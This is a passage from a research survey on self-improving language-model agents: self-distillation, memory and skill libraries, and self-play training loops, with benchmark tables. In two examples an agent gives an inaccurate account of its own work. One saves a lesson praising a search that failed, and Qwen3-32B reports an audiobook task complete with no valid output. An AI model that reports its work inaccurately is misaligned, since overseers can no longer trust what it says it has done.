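GRPO learns nothing when all eight attempts in a group fail, but self-distillation can still learn from feedback on the failures. Programs that fail in different ways return different error messages, and each message can change the teacher's predictions. On competitive programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to 48.8% accuracy with self-distillation, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. They also trained on individual problems for which the base model's pass@64 was below 0.03, and found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. Most of those solutions count as capability creation at k = 64, although each run specialised the model to a single problem.

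Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Through Privileged Retrospective Distillation*, apply hindsight to longer tasks. After each attempt, the privileged copy sees four things that the agent did not see while acting: two similar tasks from past experience that it solved, general lessons it has written about that type of task, its own reflection on the attempt, and everything that happened after the current step. It then scores the original actions, and the student trains to match its probabilities. The researchers ran ten rounds of 200 tasks, with one attempt at each:

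| Task and model | Before training | Hints in the prompt, no training | After training, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks), 8B | 62.9 | 65.4 | 76.6 |
| ALFWorld, 14B | 69.3 | 72.0 | 79.6 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments), 8B | 15.6 | 19.6 | 23.4 |
| ScienceWorld, 14B | 12.9 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| SearchQA (questions with search), 8B | 35.4 | 37.7 | 37.9 |
| SearchQA, 14B | 35.4 | 41.4 | 38.7 |

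On ALFWorld, the trained models did much better than the original models with hints, so training had stored something lasting in the weights. On SearchQA, hints raised the 14B model's score by six points, but training kept only about half of that gain. Perhaps advice on searching one topic transfers poorly to others, whereas household tasks share a lot of structure. The gains show no consistent trend with model size, and two sizes would be too few to establish one.

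Zhou and colleagues say the update uses no ground-truth solutions or checker rewards. That is true of the loss, but on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld the environment's success signal determines which past attempts can serve as examples. Without those examples, the 8B model scored 15.1 on ScienceWorld, slightly below where it started. Much of the improvement on that benchmark therefore seems to depend on knowing which attempts worked.

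The teacher also needs some protection from the student's errors. When the teacher's weights were updated from the student's after every round, success on ALFWorld rose to 80.3% in round seven but fell to zero by round ten. When the original model remained the teacher throughout, success never exceeded 68.2%. Zhou and colleagues therefore update the teacher until performance first drops, then freeze it at its best version.

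In *OPD-Evolver*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use hindsight to train an agent to manage its own memory. They score each saved note by comparing average rewards on tasks where the agent used it with those on tasks where the software retrieved it but the agent left it out. The agent, as the student, learns from a copy of itself that is given extra information. When the agent chooses notes, the copy is given these scores. When the agent acts, the copy is given useful notes and a successful attempt at a related task, while the student works without notes. When the agent writes notes, the copy is told how valuable they later proved, and when the agent merges or deletes them, the copy is told how valuable, well-used and redundant each one is.

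On three sets of coding tasks, the trained agent solved about 3 to 4 percentage points more at 4B and 3 to 7 points more at 9B, even with its memory removed. The two models come from different Qwen generations, so size may not explain the difference. With memory but no distillation, the 4B agent solved 39.2% of the database tasks, barely more than the 38.9% it solved without memory. Distillation raised this to 45.9%, so the small model apparently had to learn to use its notes before they helped much.

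### Gains without a useful hint

A better score after self-distillation doesn't prove that the hint taught the model anything. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training Qwen3-1.7B to match a teacher that saw the solution lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 14.8% to about 9.4% and shortened its replies. A teacher given the solution has less need to explore, so the student learned to explore less.

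The standard method improves scores, but it caps each token's contribution to the loss. In the earlier example, the teacher gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the student gives them 50% each. The first token's contribution is far above the cap that He and colleagues used, so it no longer raises the student's probability for that token. They show that the update then moves the student towards 45% and 55%, away from the teacher. With this cap, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, while its replies more than doubled in length.

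The researchers then trained models to move away from the teacher. Qwen3-8B reached 71.5% within 30 updates even when the teacher's hint was the solution to an unrelated problem. Qwen3 models have a separate mode for long reasoning, which they kept switched off, so the training probably brought out an ability the model already had. This is strong evidence that some gains credited to the hint are amplification. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) likewise questions whether the hint has to be correct, and cites several studies in which self-distillation made models worse at long reasoning.

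Longer reasoning can't explain every result. Hübotter and colleagues' method reached higher accuracy than GRPO while producing replies up to 11 times shorter, and in the ScienceWorld experiment the content of the hint clearly mattered.

### Format, capacity and mismatch

A student model may learn little from a teacher because of a problem with format, a lack of capacity, or a mismatch between the teacher's text and the text the student tends to produce. Format problems are the easiest to detect and are easy to fix, as Kang and colleagues found with their student models, though the smallest still wrote more invalid code than the others after training.

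Mismatch is likely when a student fails with one teacher's text but learns the same task from another's. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison runs, fine-tuning the 8B model on correct ALFWorld trajectories cut its success rate from 62.9% to 34.1%, whereas hindsight on its own attempts raised it. The model could evidently learn the task, even though the correct trajectories were bad training data for it.

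Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolACE-DEV*, argue that examples outside a student model's knowledge cause it to hallucinate and to memorise instead of generalising, but they cite other studies for this and don't test it. In their own experiments, training that included 20,000 tool-call examples from GPT-4, a stronger model, raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 64.5% to 81.7% on a tool-calling benchmark. Up to three rounds of training on its own outputs then added less than one point. With the same method, a 7B Qwen model improved in every self-training round, while a 3B model got worse in the last round and a 1.5B model levelled off. They suggest that small models overfit after a round or two and then generate less varied data.

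A lack of capacity is the hardest of the three to establish, because the student has to fail however the developer presents the material. The 0.5B agent scored 3.3% on AIME problems after training with good tools and correct examples. This looks like a capacity limit, but nobody tried easier problems first or a teacher closer to the agent's own level. Li and colleagues' smallest students also looked as if they lacked capacity until they trained on shorter solutions. Before concluding that a model is too small, a developer could train it on several versions of the solutions, including any correct ones it wrote itself.

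## Memory and skill libraries with fixed weights

Distillation stores what an agent has learned in its weights. Developers can also leave the weights alone, save the lesson as text and show it to the model on later tasks. The text might be a short note, a record of a past attempt or a skill file, which the model opens when it needs instructions for a particular kind of task. This avoids the cost of training and works even when the developer can't change the model's weights. But the model has to understand the lesson and act on it, sometimes dozens of steps after reading it.

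### From an attempt to a lesson that the agent follows

Suppose an agent has to add up a user's purchases in a shopping app. The app lists five purchases per page, the agent reads only the first page, and its total is wrong. For the agent to do better next time, the software has to record the attempt, summarise it as a lesson ("keep asking for pages until one comes back empty"), store the lesson and retrieve it for a later task. The model then has to follow the lesson. If each of these five steps works 80% of the time, the lesson guides the agent in about a third of the tasks where it would help.

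Recording can fail without anyone noticing. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe adding memory to an IBM assistant, but one part of the software never saved anything. The software gave no error message, and an evaluation on 50 tasks found no significant benefit.

A lesson can be wrong even when many attempts seem to support it. In the same project, several attempts produced the lesson that an agent should stop when a page contains fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was five, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously passed. After the researchers reworded the lesson by hand, the agent passed again. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another faulty lesson, from an agent that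 had to look at a statue under a desk lamp in a simulated house. The agent searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf and left it there. It ran out of steps while looking for the lamp, but in the lesson it saved, it praised its own systematic search.

Stored lessons also include many near-duplicates, which can crowd other advice out of the search results. Merging them helps, but too much merging discards useful detail. In Jayaram and colleagues' tests, twelve general rules raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 2.9 points, while a fuller set of 191 guidelines, most of them drawn from a single lesson each, raised it by 9.5.

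Retrieval is also far from perfect. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, tested how often a search finds the past bug fix that a benchmark labels as related to a new bug. Their method ranked that fix first for 68.7% of bugs, and four existing memory systems did so for 23% to 56%.

### Writing skills and using them

Most studies measure the whole cycle at once, so a poor result could come from bad lessons or from a model that fails to use good ones. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, measured the quality of the lessons and the model's use of them separately. An agent attempts a batch of tasks, then a second model (the writer) reads the attempts and edits the agent's skill files. The agent uses the edited files on the next batch. Each attempt is scored before the writer reads it.

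The experiments used seven models and three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from Python projects, MCP-Atlas has 500 requests that each need several tool calls, and SkillsBench has 86 tasks in areas such as data analysis and audio. On MCP-Atlas, the writer could also edit the agent's prompt and memories.

Lin and colleagues had all seven models write skills for the same three agents. On any benchmark, the agents' average gain differed by at most 3.1 points between the best and worst writers, and the best writer varied by benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, produced the largest average gain on SkillsBench (3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6). On one data-processing task, Qwen3.5-9B and Opus wrote skills with the same five steps, including a filter that the agent had left out without a skill. The agent solved the task with either skill.

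Some differences are larger than the averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.4% on SkillsBench with skills written by Qwen3.5-9B but 22.1% with those of three other writers, below its 24.4% with no skills. On MCP-Atlas, the average gain ranged from 0.6 to 3.6 points. How well a model solves tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well it writes skills, but the choice of writer may still matter for a particular agent.

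To compare how well models use skills, Lin and colleagues tested six agents with three writers each. The table gives each agent's score without any updates, followed by its score with whichever writer helped it most:

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% → 8.0% | 3.6% → 4.6% | 0.0% → 5.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% → 40.0% | 25.0% → 29.3% | 4.7% → 5.8% |
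| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% → 42.0% | 28.0% → 35.0% | 0.0% → 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% → 68.4% | 42.4% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% → 76.0% | 54.0% → 57.2% | 24.4% → 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% → 76.8% | 61.0% → 64.6% | 25.6% → 31.4% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the two mid-level models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, gained 19.3 and 15.8 points. The weakest model gained 4.4, and the three strongest gained less than 3 each (2.6 for Opus). Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-level models benefit most, because strong models have less room to improve and weak ones can't make good use of the skills.

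Percentage points may exaggerate the weak model's disadvantage, though. Qwen3-32B more than doubled its success rate, from 3.6% to 8.0%. Its odds of success, p/(1 − p), rose by a factor of 2.3, compared with 2.6 for Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for GPT-OSS-120B. By that measure, the skills helped all three models about equally. How the agents actually used their skills is better evidence that weak models have trouble using them.

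### Opening a skill and sticking to it

On SkillsBench, Lin and colleagues recorded how often each agent opened at least one skill. Another model then judged whether the agent had followed the skills it opened. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts in which the agent did both:

| Agent | Opened a skill | Followed it once open | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 14% | 4% |
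| GPT-OSS-120B | 45% | 44% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 60% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96% | 35% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 73% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 76% | 72% |

Lin and colleagues call the first kind of problem an activation failure. In one case, Qwen3-32B picked the right skill but put the request to open it in the same JSON object as its reasoning and plan. The environment accepted only one action at a time, so it rejected the whole request, and the agent worked without the skill. This is a malformed tool call like those discussed earlier, but here the agent could continue without detecting that the skill hadn't opened.

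In an adherence failure, the agent opens the skill but does not follow its instructions. Another skill explained how to turn an essay into an audiobook and listed alternative speech programs to try if the first one failed. Qwen3-32B tried the first program, which stopped with a missing-file error. It never tried the alternatives, and by its tenth turn it had reported the task complete despite producing no valid output.

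Models also followed skills less closely as an attempt went on. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's average adherence score was 0.52 just after it opened a skill, 0.22 halfway through and 0.13 at the end. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80. To benefit from long skill files, a model therefore probably needs to be able to follow instructions throughout a long task. As with tool calls, small error rates add up. A model that follows each of ten essential instructions 95% of the time follows all ten in only about 60% of attempts.

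Some of the decline may result from failure rather than cause it, since an agent that is already stuck is less likely to carry out the later instructions. These measurements also don't fit the benchmark scores exactly. Opus passed 17.7% of the attempts in which it opened a skill. Even if it had passed all the remaining attempts, its overall score would be about 21%, but it scored at least 26.7% with every writer. The measurements may come from a different set of attempts or use stricter grading. Lin and colleagues also collected them only on SkillsBench, so the data may not explain the results on SWE-bench Verified, where Qwen3-235B gained the most.

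### The starting score is a poor guide

Results on SkillsBench are evidence against a minimum starting score for benefiting from memory, because models with similar starting scores gained very different amounts. Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B started within about one task of each other, but Haiku gained 13 tasks and Qwen3-235B gained one. GPT-OSS-120B started at zero and gained six. Haiku followed its skills in 48% of attempts and Qwen3-235B in 34%, but this difference seems too small to explain the gap in their gains.

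Jayaram and colleagues found a similar mismatch on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate nine simulated apps. Each model wrote lessons from its own training attempts, merged them into guidelines and then received the guidelines on 168 new tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

| Model | No memory | All of its guidelines | Best setup tested |
|---|---|---|---|
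| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

Jayaram and colleagues describe Gemma as too weak to apply memory, but Gemma started more than 20 points above gpt-oss-120b, the model that gained the most. gpt-oss-120b also gained on all three of Lin and colleagues' benchmarks, so its improvement probably isn't specific to AppWorld. Gemma may have written worse guidelines or made mistakes that guidelines don't fix. Jayaram and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because every model used its own guidelines.

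gpt-oss-120b did best with about 29 selected guidelines rather than its full set of 199. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that weak models do better with less memory. But the model solved only seven more tasks with the selected guidelines than with the full set, and the researchers chose the best of four setups using the test set itself. They estimate that differences below about five tasks could be noise. The 19-task gain from the full set is more reliable because they had decided in advance to test that setup.

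### When memory makes a strong model worse

Chen and colleagues gave five Claude models a short summary of a related bug fix at the start of each of 99 programming tasks. In one version, a search chose the summary. In another, the researchers supplied a summary about twice as long, written from the past fix that the benchmark labels as related, so retrieval couldn't fail:

| Model | No memory | Retrieved summary | Labelled summary |
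|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 24.2% | 23.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2% | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.5% | 39.4% | 42.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

The two strongest models also did worse in both versions that added the code changes from the past fix, and Sonnet 5 fell as low as 43.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the summary replaces the reasoning of a model that would have found the bug unaided.

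Each result comes from one run, and all four memory versions for a model are compared with the same no-memory run. One lucky run without memory could therefore make all four look harmful. Sonnet 4.5 solved 23, 26 and 25 tasks in three runs without memory, so Opus 4.8's drop of eight tasks is probably too large to be due to luck alone. Sonnet 5's drop of two with the summary could easily be noise.

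The benefit for the weaker models is uncertain as well. Over three runs, the full REM system raised Sonnet 4.5's average from 24.9% to 27.6%, which is not a statistically significant gain (p = 0.22). The 17% reduction in computation is clearer.

Memory can help strong models as well as hurt them. On the hardest tier of a more difficult set of AppWorld tasks, 12 guidelines raised Opus 4.6's score from 73.3% to 83.1%. Those guidelines concerned apps the agent used repeatedly, whereas a REM summary describes one old bug that may have little to do with the new one.

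### Lessons from failure

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents can learn from failures alone. For each model, they chose tasks it had failed three times in a row. The agent started with an empty memory, saved lessons only from failed attempts and never saw the official verdict or a correct solution. The experiments covered ten models, three kinds of memory system and four environments, including simulated households and websites.

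After each update, the agent retried the tasks that had produced the new lessons and often solved some of them. On four websites, for example, its success rate on these retries ranged from 3.5% to 15.4%. But performance on new tasks usually stayed about the same or fell, and a longer run of 800 household tasks gave the same result. The successful retries may also be partly due to luck, because an agent sometimes solves a task after failing it several times, and the main experiment had no matching retries without the lessons.

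Many of the lessons were wrong. Human annotators found that Qwen3.5-27B misidentified the cause of failure in 39% of its updates on the household tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 31% with the same memory system. Other lessons dropped an important condition, as when "go back before starting a new search" became "always go back from a results page".

Even with only the lessons that people had verified, the agent did no better on new tasks than it did with no memory in four of five comparisons. The correct lessons were often too specific to the task that had produced them. Giving the agent the official feedback helped a little, as did letting it return to the environment to investigate.

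Lessons from successful attempts transferred much better. They came from tasks that the model had solved in all three preliminary attempts, so the agent was writing down methods it could already use reliably, which fits amplification. But the comparison changed the tasks as well as the outcomes, and easier tasks may produce better lessons.

These results suggest another reason for Qwen3-32B's small gains in Lin and colleagues' study. Each agent's skills came from its own attempts, and Qwen3-32B failed more than 96% of the SWE-bench tasks before any updates, so the skill writer had few successes to learn from. Giving every agent the same skills would separate the effect of poor skills from the effect of using skills poorly.

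### Why memory loops level off

Memory loops often improve quickly and then plateau. In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this pattern in four methods that repeatedly revise a system for answering questions about past conversations. A revision might change how the system extracts memories, searches them or writes its answers. The loop normally keeps a revision if it raises the total score on a development set.

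If p is the system's current accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers that a revision repairs and h is the share of correct answers that it breaks, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − ph

Suppose each revision repairs 20% of the wrong answers and breaks 5% of the correct ones. At 50% accuracy, a revision adds 7.5 percentage points. At 80%, it gains 4 points from repairs and loses 4 from broken answers, so accuracy stops improving. Real loops do worse because the repair rate falls once the easy problems are gone. Fang and colleagues tested six loop variants on each of three benchmarks. Repairs became less common in the second half of the run in all 18 cases, and late revisions broke at least as many answers as they repaired in 16 of them.

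Revisions break correct answers mainly because all questions share the same components. A new search setting may find the missing fact for one question but retrieve less useful notes for another. In three of the loops, the retrieved notes had changed for 427 of the 499 broken answers.

Much of the apparent progress was also noise. When the researchers reran unchanged systems, 2% to 11% of outcomes switched between right and wrong. Depending on the method, 50% to 96% of accepted revisions changed the score by an amount that this variation alone could explain. One method, MemPro, gained 16.2 points on its development questions but only 3.8 on new ones.

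Fang and colleagues then changed MemPro to evaluate each revision twice, narrow any revision that broke correct answers, and keep a revision only if its repeatable fixes outnumbered its repeatable losses. Development accuracy rose from 86.7% to 92.3%, and results varied much less between runs. The gain on new questions did not clearly improve. It was 3.5 points, compared with 3.8 for the original method. In a separate set of matched runs, it was 4.8 points compared with 3.2, a difference within the margin of error.

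### Small models that benefit

Small models can benefit from memory when software selects the relevant examples for them. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) tested this in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen where recipes need 10 to 63 steps. They filled a memory with 50 successful runs by Qwen3-235B. At each step, the software found the most similar past situation and showed the agent what Qwen3-235B did next. This raised Qwen3-30B's success rate from 27% to 42% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's from 19% to 26%, without training either language model.

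This design avoids both problems that Lin and colleagues observed. The software inserts the example automatically, so the agent doesn't have to open a skill. The agent also receives a new suggestion at every step, so it doesn't have to remember a long procedure. In Robotouille, the software also lists the valid actions and the immediate result of each. A small model that can't follow a ten-step skill file might still choose well from such a list.

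The memories came from a much larger model, so this is closer to distillation than to self-improvement. It shows that Qwen3-30B could use a good memory, but not that it could have built a useful one from its own attempts.

*MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence about small models. It trains a small separate network to choose instructions for writing memories, while the language model stays fixed. With Llama-3.1-8B, MemSkill scored highest of eight memory methods on two tests about long conversations, but by less than one point on each. The comparison didn't include the model without memory, so it doesn't show how much memory helped.

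The effect is much clearer for Llama-3.3-70B on ALFWorld's household tasks. When its prompt contained no examples, memories built from expert runs raised its success rate from 18.7% to 57.7%. Worked examples alone raised it to 68.0%, and examples and memory together raised it to 80.4%. Much of the benefit of memory therefore seems to come from showing the model how to do this kind of task, which a few ordinary examples also do. On AppWorld, MemSkill raised the same model from 21.0% to 26.7% without examples in the prompt, but added less than a point with them.

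### Near-misses and new information

Jayaram and colleagues read hundreds of trajectories and concluded that the agents rarely failed for lack of knowledge. Typically, an agent knew an app's functions but read too few pages or chose the wrong contact. They therefore expect memory to turn near-misses into successes, and not to help with tasks that a model can't do at all. The gains for gpt-oss-120b by difficulty only partly support this:

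| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved without memory | Solved with selected guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 57 | 38 | 47 |
| Medium | 48 | 17 | 27 |
| Hard | 63 | 12 | 20 |

Jayaram and colleagues call the hard tier a ceiling for this model because, even with memory, it completed every variant of a task in only two of the 21 hard scenarios, up from one. But memory also helped it solve eight more individual hard tasks. Those eight might have been near-misses too. Testing this would require running the model many times without memory on the newly solved tasks, which none of these studies did.

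Fang and colleagues' replays suggest that many of the questions recorded as repaired would turn out to be near-misses. When they reran MemPro's starting system, unchanged, on the questions it had got wrong on one benchmark, it answered 31% of them correctly. A loop that records such a question as repaired has not amplified any capability.

At small k, however, memory counts as creating a capability when it contains information the model can't get any other way, although the capability belongs to the whole system rather than the model. Suppose a user once mentioned the date of a friend's wedding, and the agent has to recall it a month later. A weak model with a saved note can answer correctly almost every time, whereas even a very strong model without one can only guess.

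Other saved facts only spare the agent some work. An agent could learn an app's default page size by looking at the first page, so a note about it makes an existing ability more reliable. A note matters more when discovering the fact takes a long experiment or an irreversible purchase. Memory can therefore extend what an agent can do even when every fact in it came from the agent's own experience, because the agent may not have time to discover everything a task requires in a single attempt.

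The model still has to be able to use what it reads. The 4B agent in *OPD-Evolver* gained almost nothing from its notes until distillation taught it to manage and apply them. In Robotouille, the memory included successful runs for all ten recipes, but the small models never completed the two hardest recipes, even when shown the next step from a similar situation.

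## Self-play and self-rewriting agents over many rounds

The memory loops in the last section worked on tasks that people supplied. In self-play, the model also writes the tasks, so in principle it never runs out of problems at the right difficulty. Self-rewriting agents keep their weights fixed and repeatedly revise their own program or prompt. In practice, the first round often brings most of the improvement, so gains often don't build from one round to the next.

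### How a model sets its own tasks

Self-play usually starts with two copies of one model. A proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and reinforcement learning trains both. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one for tasks near the limit of the solver's ability. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, sample ten answers to each maths question and give the proposer

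reward = 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|

where p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one. If five of the ten match, the reward is 1. If nine match, it is 0.2. The proposer loses reward for questions that closely resemble others in the same batch. Aiming for 50% also suits GRPO, which gets a training signal from nearly every group at that success rate.

R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Suppose the right answer is 15, but the solver answers 12 five times, 15 three times and something else twice. Training then rewards 12 and makes the right answer less likely. This is close to the sharpening described in the theory section, since training on each question pushes the solver towards the answer it already gave most often. The solver can still improve if it is usually right, or if improvements on one question carry over to others.

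### R-Zero: early gains and worsening labels

Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero on pretrained-only Qwen3 models, with 15 solver updates per round. The table gives average scores on seven maths benchmarks:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
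| 8B | 48.6 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 53.6 | – |

The 4B model gained 5.5 points in the first round and one more point over the next two rounds, then lost 2.6 points in the fourth. The smaller models stopped improving sooner.

The labels also got worse. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the solver's majority answers with GPT-4o's, which they assumed were correct. Agreement fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%. The questions had also become harder, since the round-one solver answered 59% of the first set correctly but 47% of the third. After three rounds of training, the solver scored 53.5% on the second set, compared with 52.5% for the base model.

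Bad labels may contribute to the decline without being its main cause. In the random-reward experiments described earlier, a Qwen model improved a great deal even when training rewarded only wrong answers. R-Zero also added less than half as many points to two Llama-based OctoThinker models as to the 4B and 8B Qwen models. Some of the gain on Qwen may therefore come from behaviors that almost any reward would bring out. A random-reward run would test this, but the main comparisons don't include one.

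Self-play can still reduce the need for labelled data. Training the 4B model on a human-labelled maths dataset alone gave a score of 49.0, about the same as R-Zero's best. Two rounds of R-Zero followed by the labelled data gave 51.3. Three rounds followed by the same data gave only 49.6, even though the model's score before the labelled data was highest after the third round. The third round apparently made the 4B model a worse starting point for further training. The 8B model showed no such drop and reached 56.8 after three rounds and the labelled data.

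### Agent0: adding a code interpreter

*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the solver a Python interpreter, so it can write code partway through an answer, read the output or error message, and continue. The proposer earns extra reward for tasks that lead the solver to use the interpreter. The solver's most common answer still serves as the label, but training gives less weight to questions where its answers disagree.

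Xia and colleagues ran three rounds. The maths averages use the same seven benchmarks as R-Zero:

| Model | Start, no interpreter | Start, with interpreter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 44.2 | 51.9 | 52.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 53.2 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.2 |

Measured from the model with an interpreter, the 8B model gained 1.9, 1.4 and 1.7 points in successive rounds, with no sign of slowing. The 4B model gained 7.7 points in the first round and 0.3 in each later round. Measured from the model without an interpreter, both sizes made most of their gains in round one, but that first-round gain includes the benefit of adding the interpreter.

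The reported improvements for the 8B model, 18% in maths and 24% in general reasoning, are relative gains over the model without an interpreter. The 24% figure also depends on a low baseline. Xia and colleagues give the untrained 8B model 51.8% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, but Huang and colleagues measured 59.0%. With the higher baseline, the gain would be about 15%.

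The round-one solver passed 64% of the first round's tasks but only 51% of the third's, which Xia and colleagues take as evidence that the tasks became harder. Some may instead have been faulty. One published example from round three divides a circle into 2,023 equal arcs and supposes that two diametrically opposite points are both red, but no two points are opposite when an odd number are equally spaced. The question also asks for a probability without describing anything random. An interpreter can't fix such a question, and it will still enter the training set if enough of the solver's answers happen to agree.

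### Tool-R0: self-play for tool calls

In Tool-R0 (February 2026), which Acikgoz and colleagues developed, the proposer writes a user's request, a menu of tools and the call it expects. The solver earns a reward for matching that call. The main experiment has three rounds of 50 updates. In each round, the proposer writes 10,000 candidate tasks and software selects 2,000 of them for the solver. The table gives average accuracy on five existing tool-calling benchmarks:

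| Starting model | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 15.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.9% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 44.0% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.1% | 40.5% |

The 92.5% relative gain corresponds to a rise of 23 percentage points for the 1.5B model, though its five final scores average 47.3%, which would make the gain about 90%. The starting models mostly wrote valid JSON, and their more common errors were choosing the wrong tool or making the wrong number of calls, so the results don't count against the idea that a model needs a minimum level of formatting ability to begin with.

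The 1.5B and 3B Qwen models started 19 points apart and finished less than a point apart. Perhaps the practice tasks taught a limited set of skills, most of which the 3B model already had. When Acikgoz and colleagues extended training to five rounds, the smaller models typically peaked around the third round and then levelled off or declined, while the 3B model kept improving slowly. R-Zero's larger models also held their gains for longer.

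These systems depend on the proposer improving along with the solver, but an untrained proposer can provide much of the benefit. R-Zero's 8B solver made about two thirds of its full gain with questions from an untrained proposer, and its 4B solver made a third. Tool-R0's 1.5B solver made nearly three quarters of its gain with a frozen proposer. But Xia and colleagues report that Agent0's solver did worse than the untrained model when they left the proposer untrained.

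### What "zero data" leaves in

"Zero data" means that people supply no training tasks or answers. They still write the prompts, rewards and filters, and the base model has already learned from an enormous amount of human text. R-Zero relies on nothing beyond these. Agent0 adds the interpreter, which can correct a calculation but doesn't confirm the final answer. Tool-R0 adds rules that check whether a task is well formed. It also had to specify details such as the domain and number of tools, because the proposer wrote repetitive tasks without them.

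Other systems use more outside input. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes and solves programming tasks, and the system checks them by running the code. The agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) use a search engine, which can return facts that the model never learned. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) starts from R-Zero's loop and adds a small set of human examples to guide the proposer.

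### Why later rounds stop helping

In slides for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Gao, Zhang and colleagues report that performance rose and then fell with every method they studied in which a model supplies its own reward. They attribute the early gains to cases where the model is confident and correct, and the eventual collapse to a breakdown in the link between confidence and correctness.

The proposer can also stop producing useful variety. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the proposer's questions became functionally repetitive early in training, though ordinary measures of wording did not detect this. Restricting the words available to the proposer kept the questions varied and improved an 8B solver by 4.4 points on average. *SQL-Zero* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, reports a similar loss of variety. Its 3B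 model scored 43.7, 45.3 and 44.0 after successive rounds. The 7B model rose from 57.4 to 58.0 and then 58.4, but its skill transferred less well to other tests. Each model was run only once, so the experiment can't identify the cause.

Other plateaus occur because the model runs out of new training material. *RemoteZero* (2026) trains a model to reason about satellite images. Over six rounds on a fixed set of queries, its test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% and began to level off. Gains resumed when the researchers kept adding new queries. A model's labels can also improve over successive rounds. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labelled problems from an existing pool, and its labels became more accurate over three rounds even as it moved on to harder problems.

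The number of useful rounds varies considerably. *Dr. Zero* made clear gains in its second round and little or no progress afterwards, while the image-and-text model in *MM-Zero* (2026) was still improving at round five. The longest run of progress is in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which attributes earlier plateaus to proposers that learn to write needlessly complicated problems. To prevent this, its model also acts as a guide, scoring each new problem for clarity and for relevance to target problems it hasn't solved. The proof checker Lean verifies the solutions.

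Within 80 rounds, this system passed the level at which the best ordinary reinforcement learning run was heading to plateau. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion weights solved more problems than a model with 671 billion weights solved with four attempts per problem. The smaller model had far more opportunity to practise, so it isn't necessarily better at mathematics overall. Still, the results show that self-play can keep producing gains for many rounds when an outside checker rules out false successes and the target problems keep the practice relevant.

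### Higher scores, pass@k and transfer

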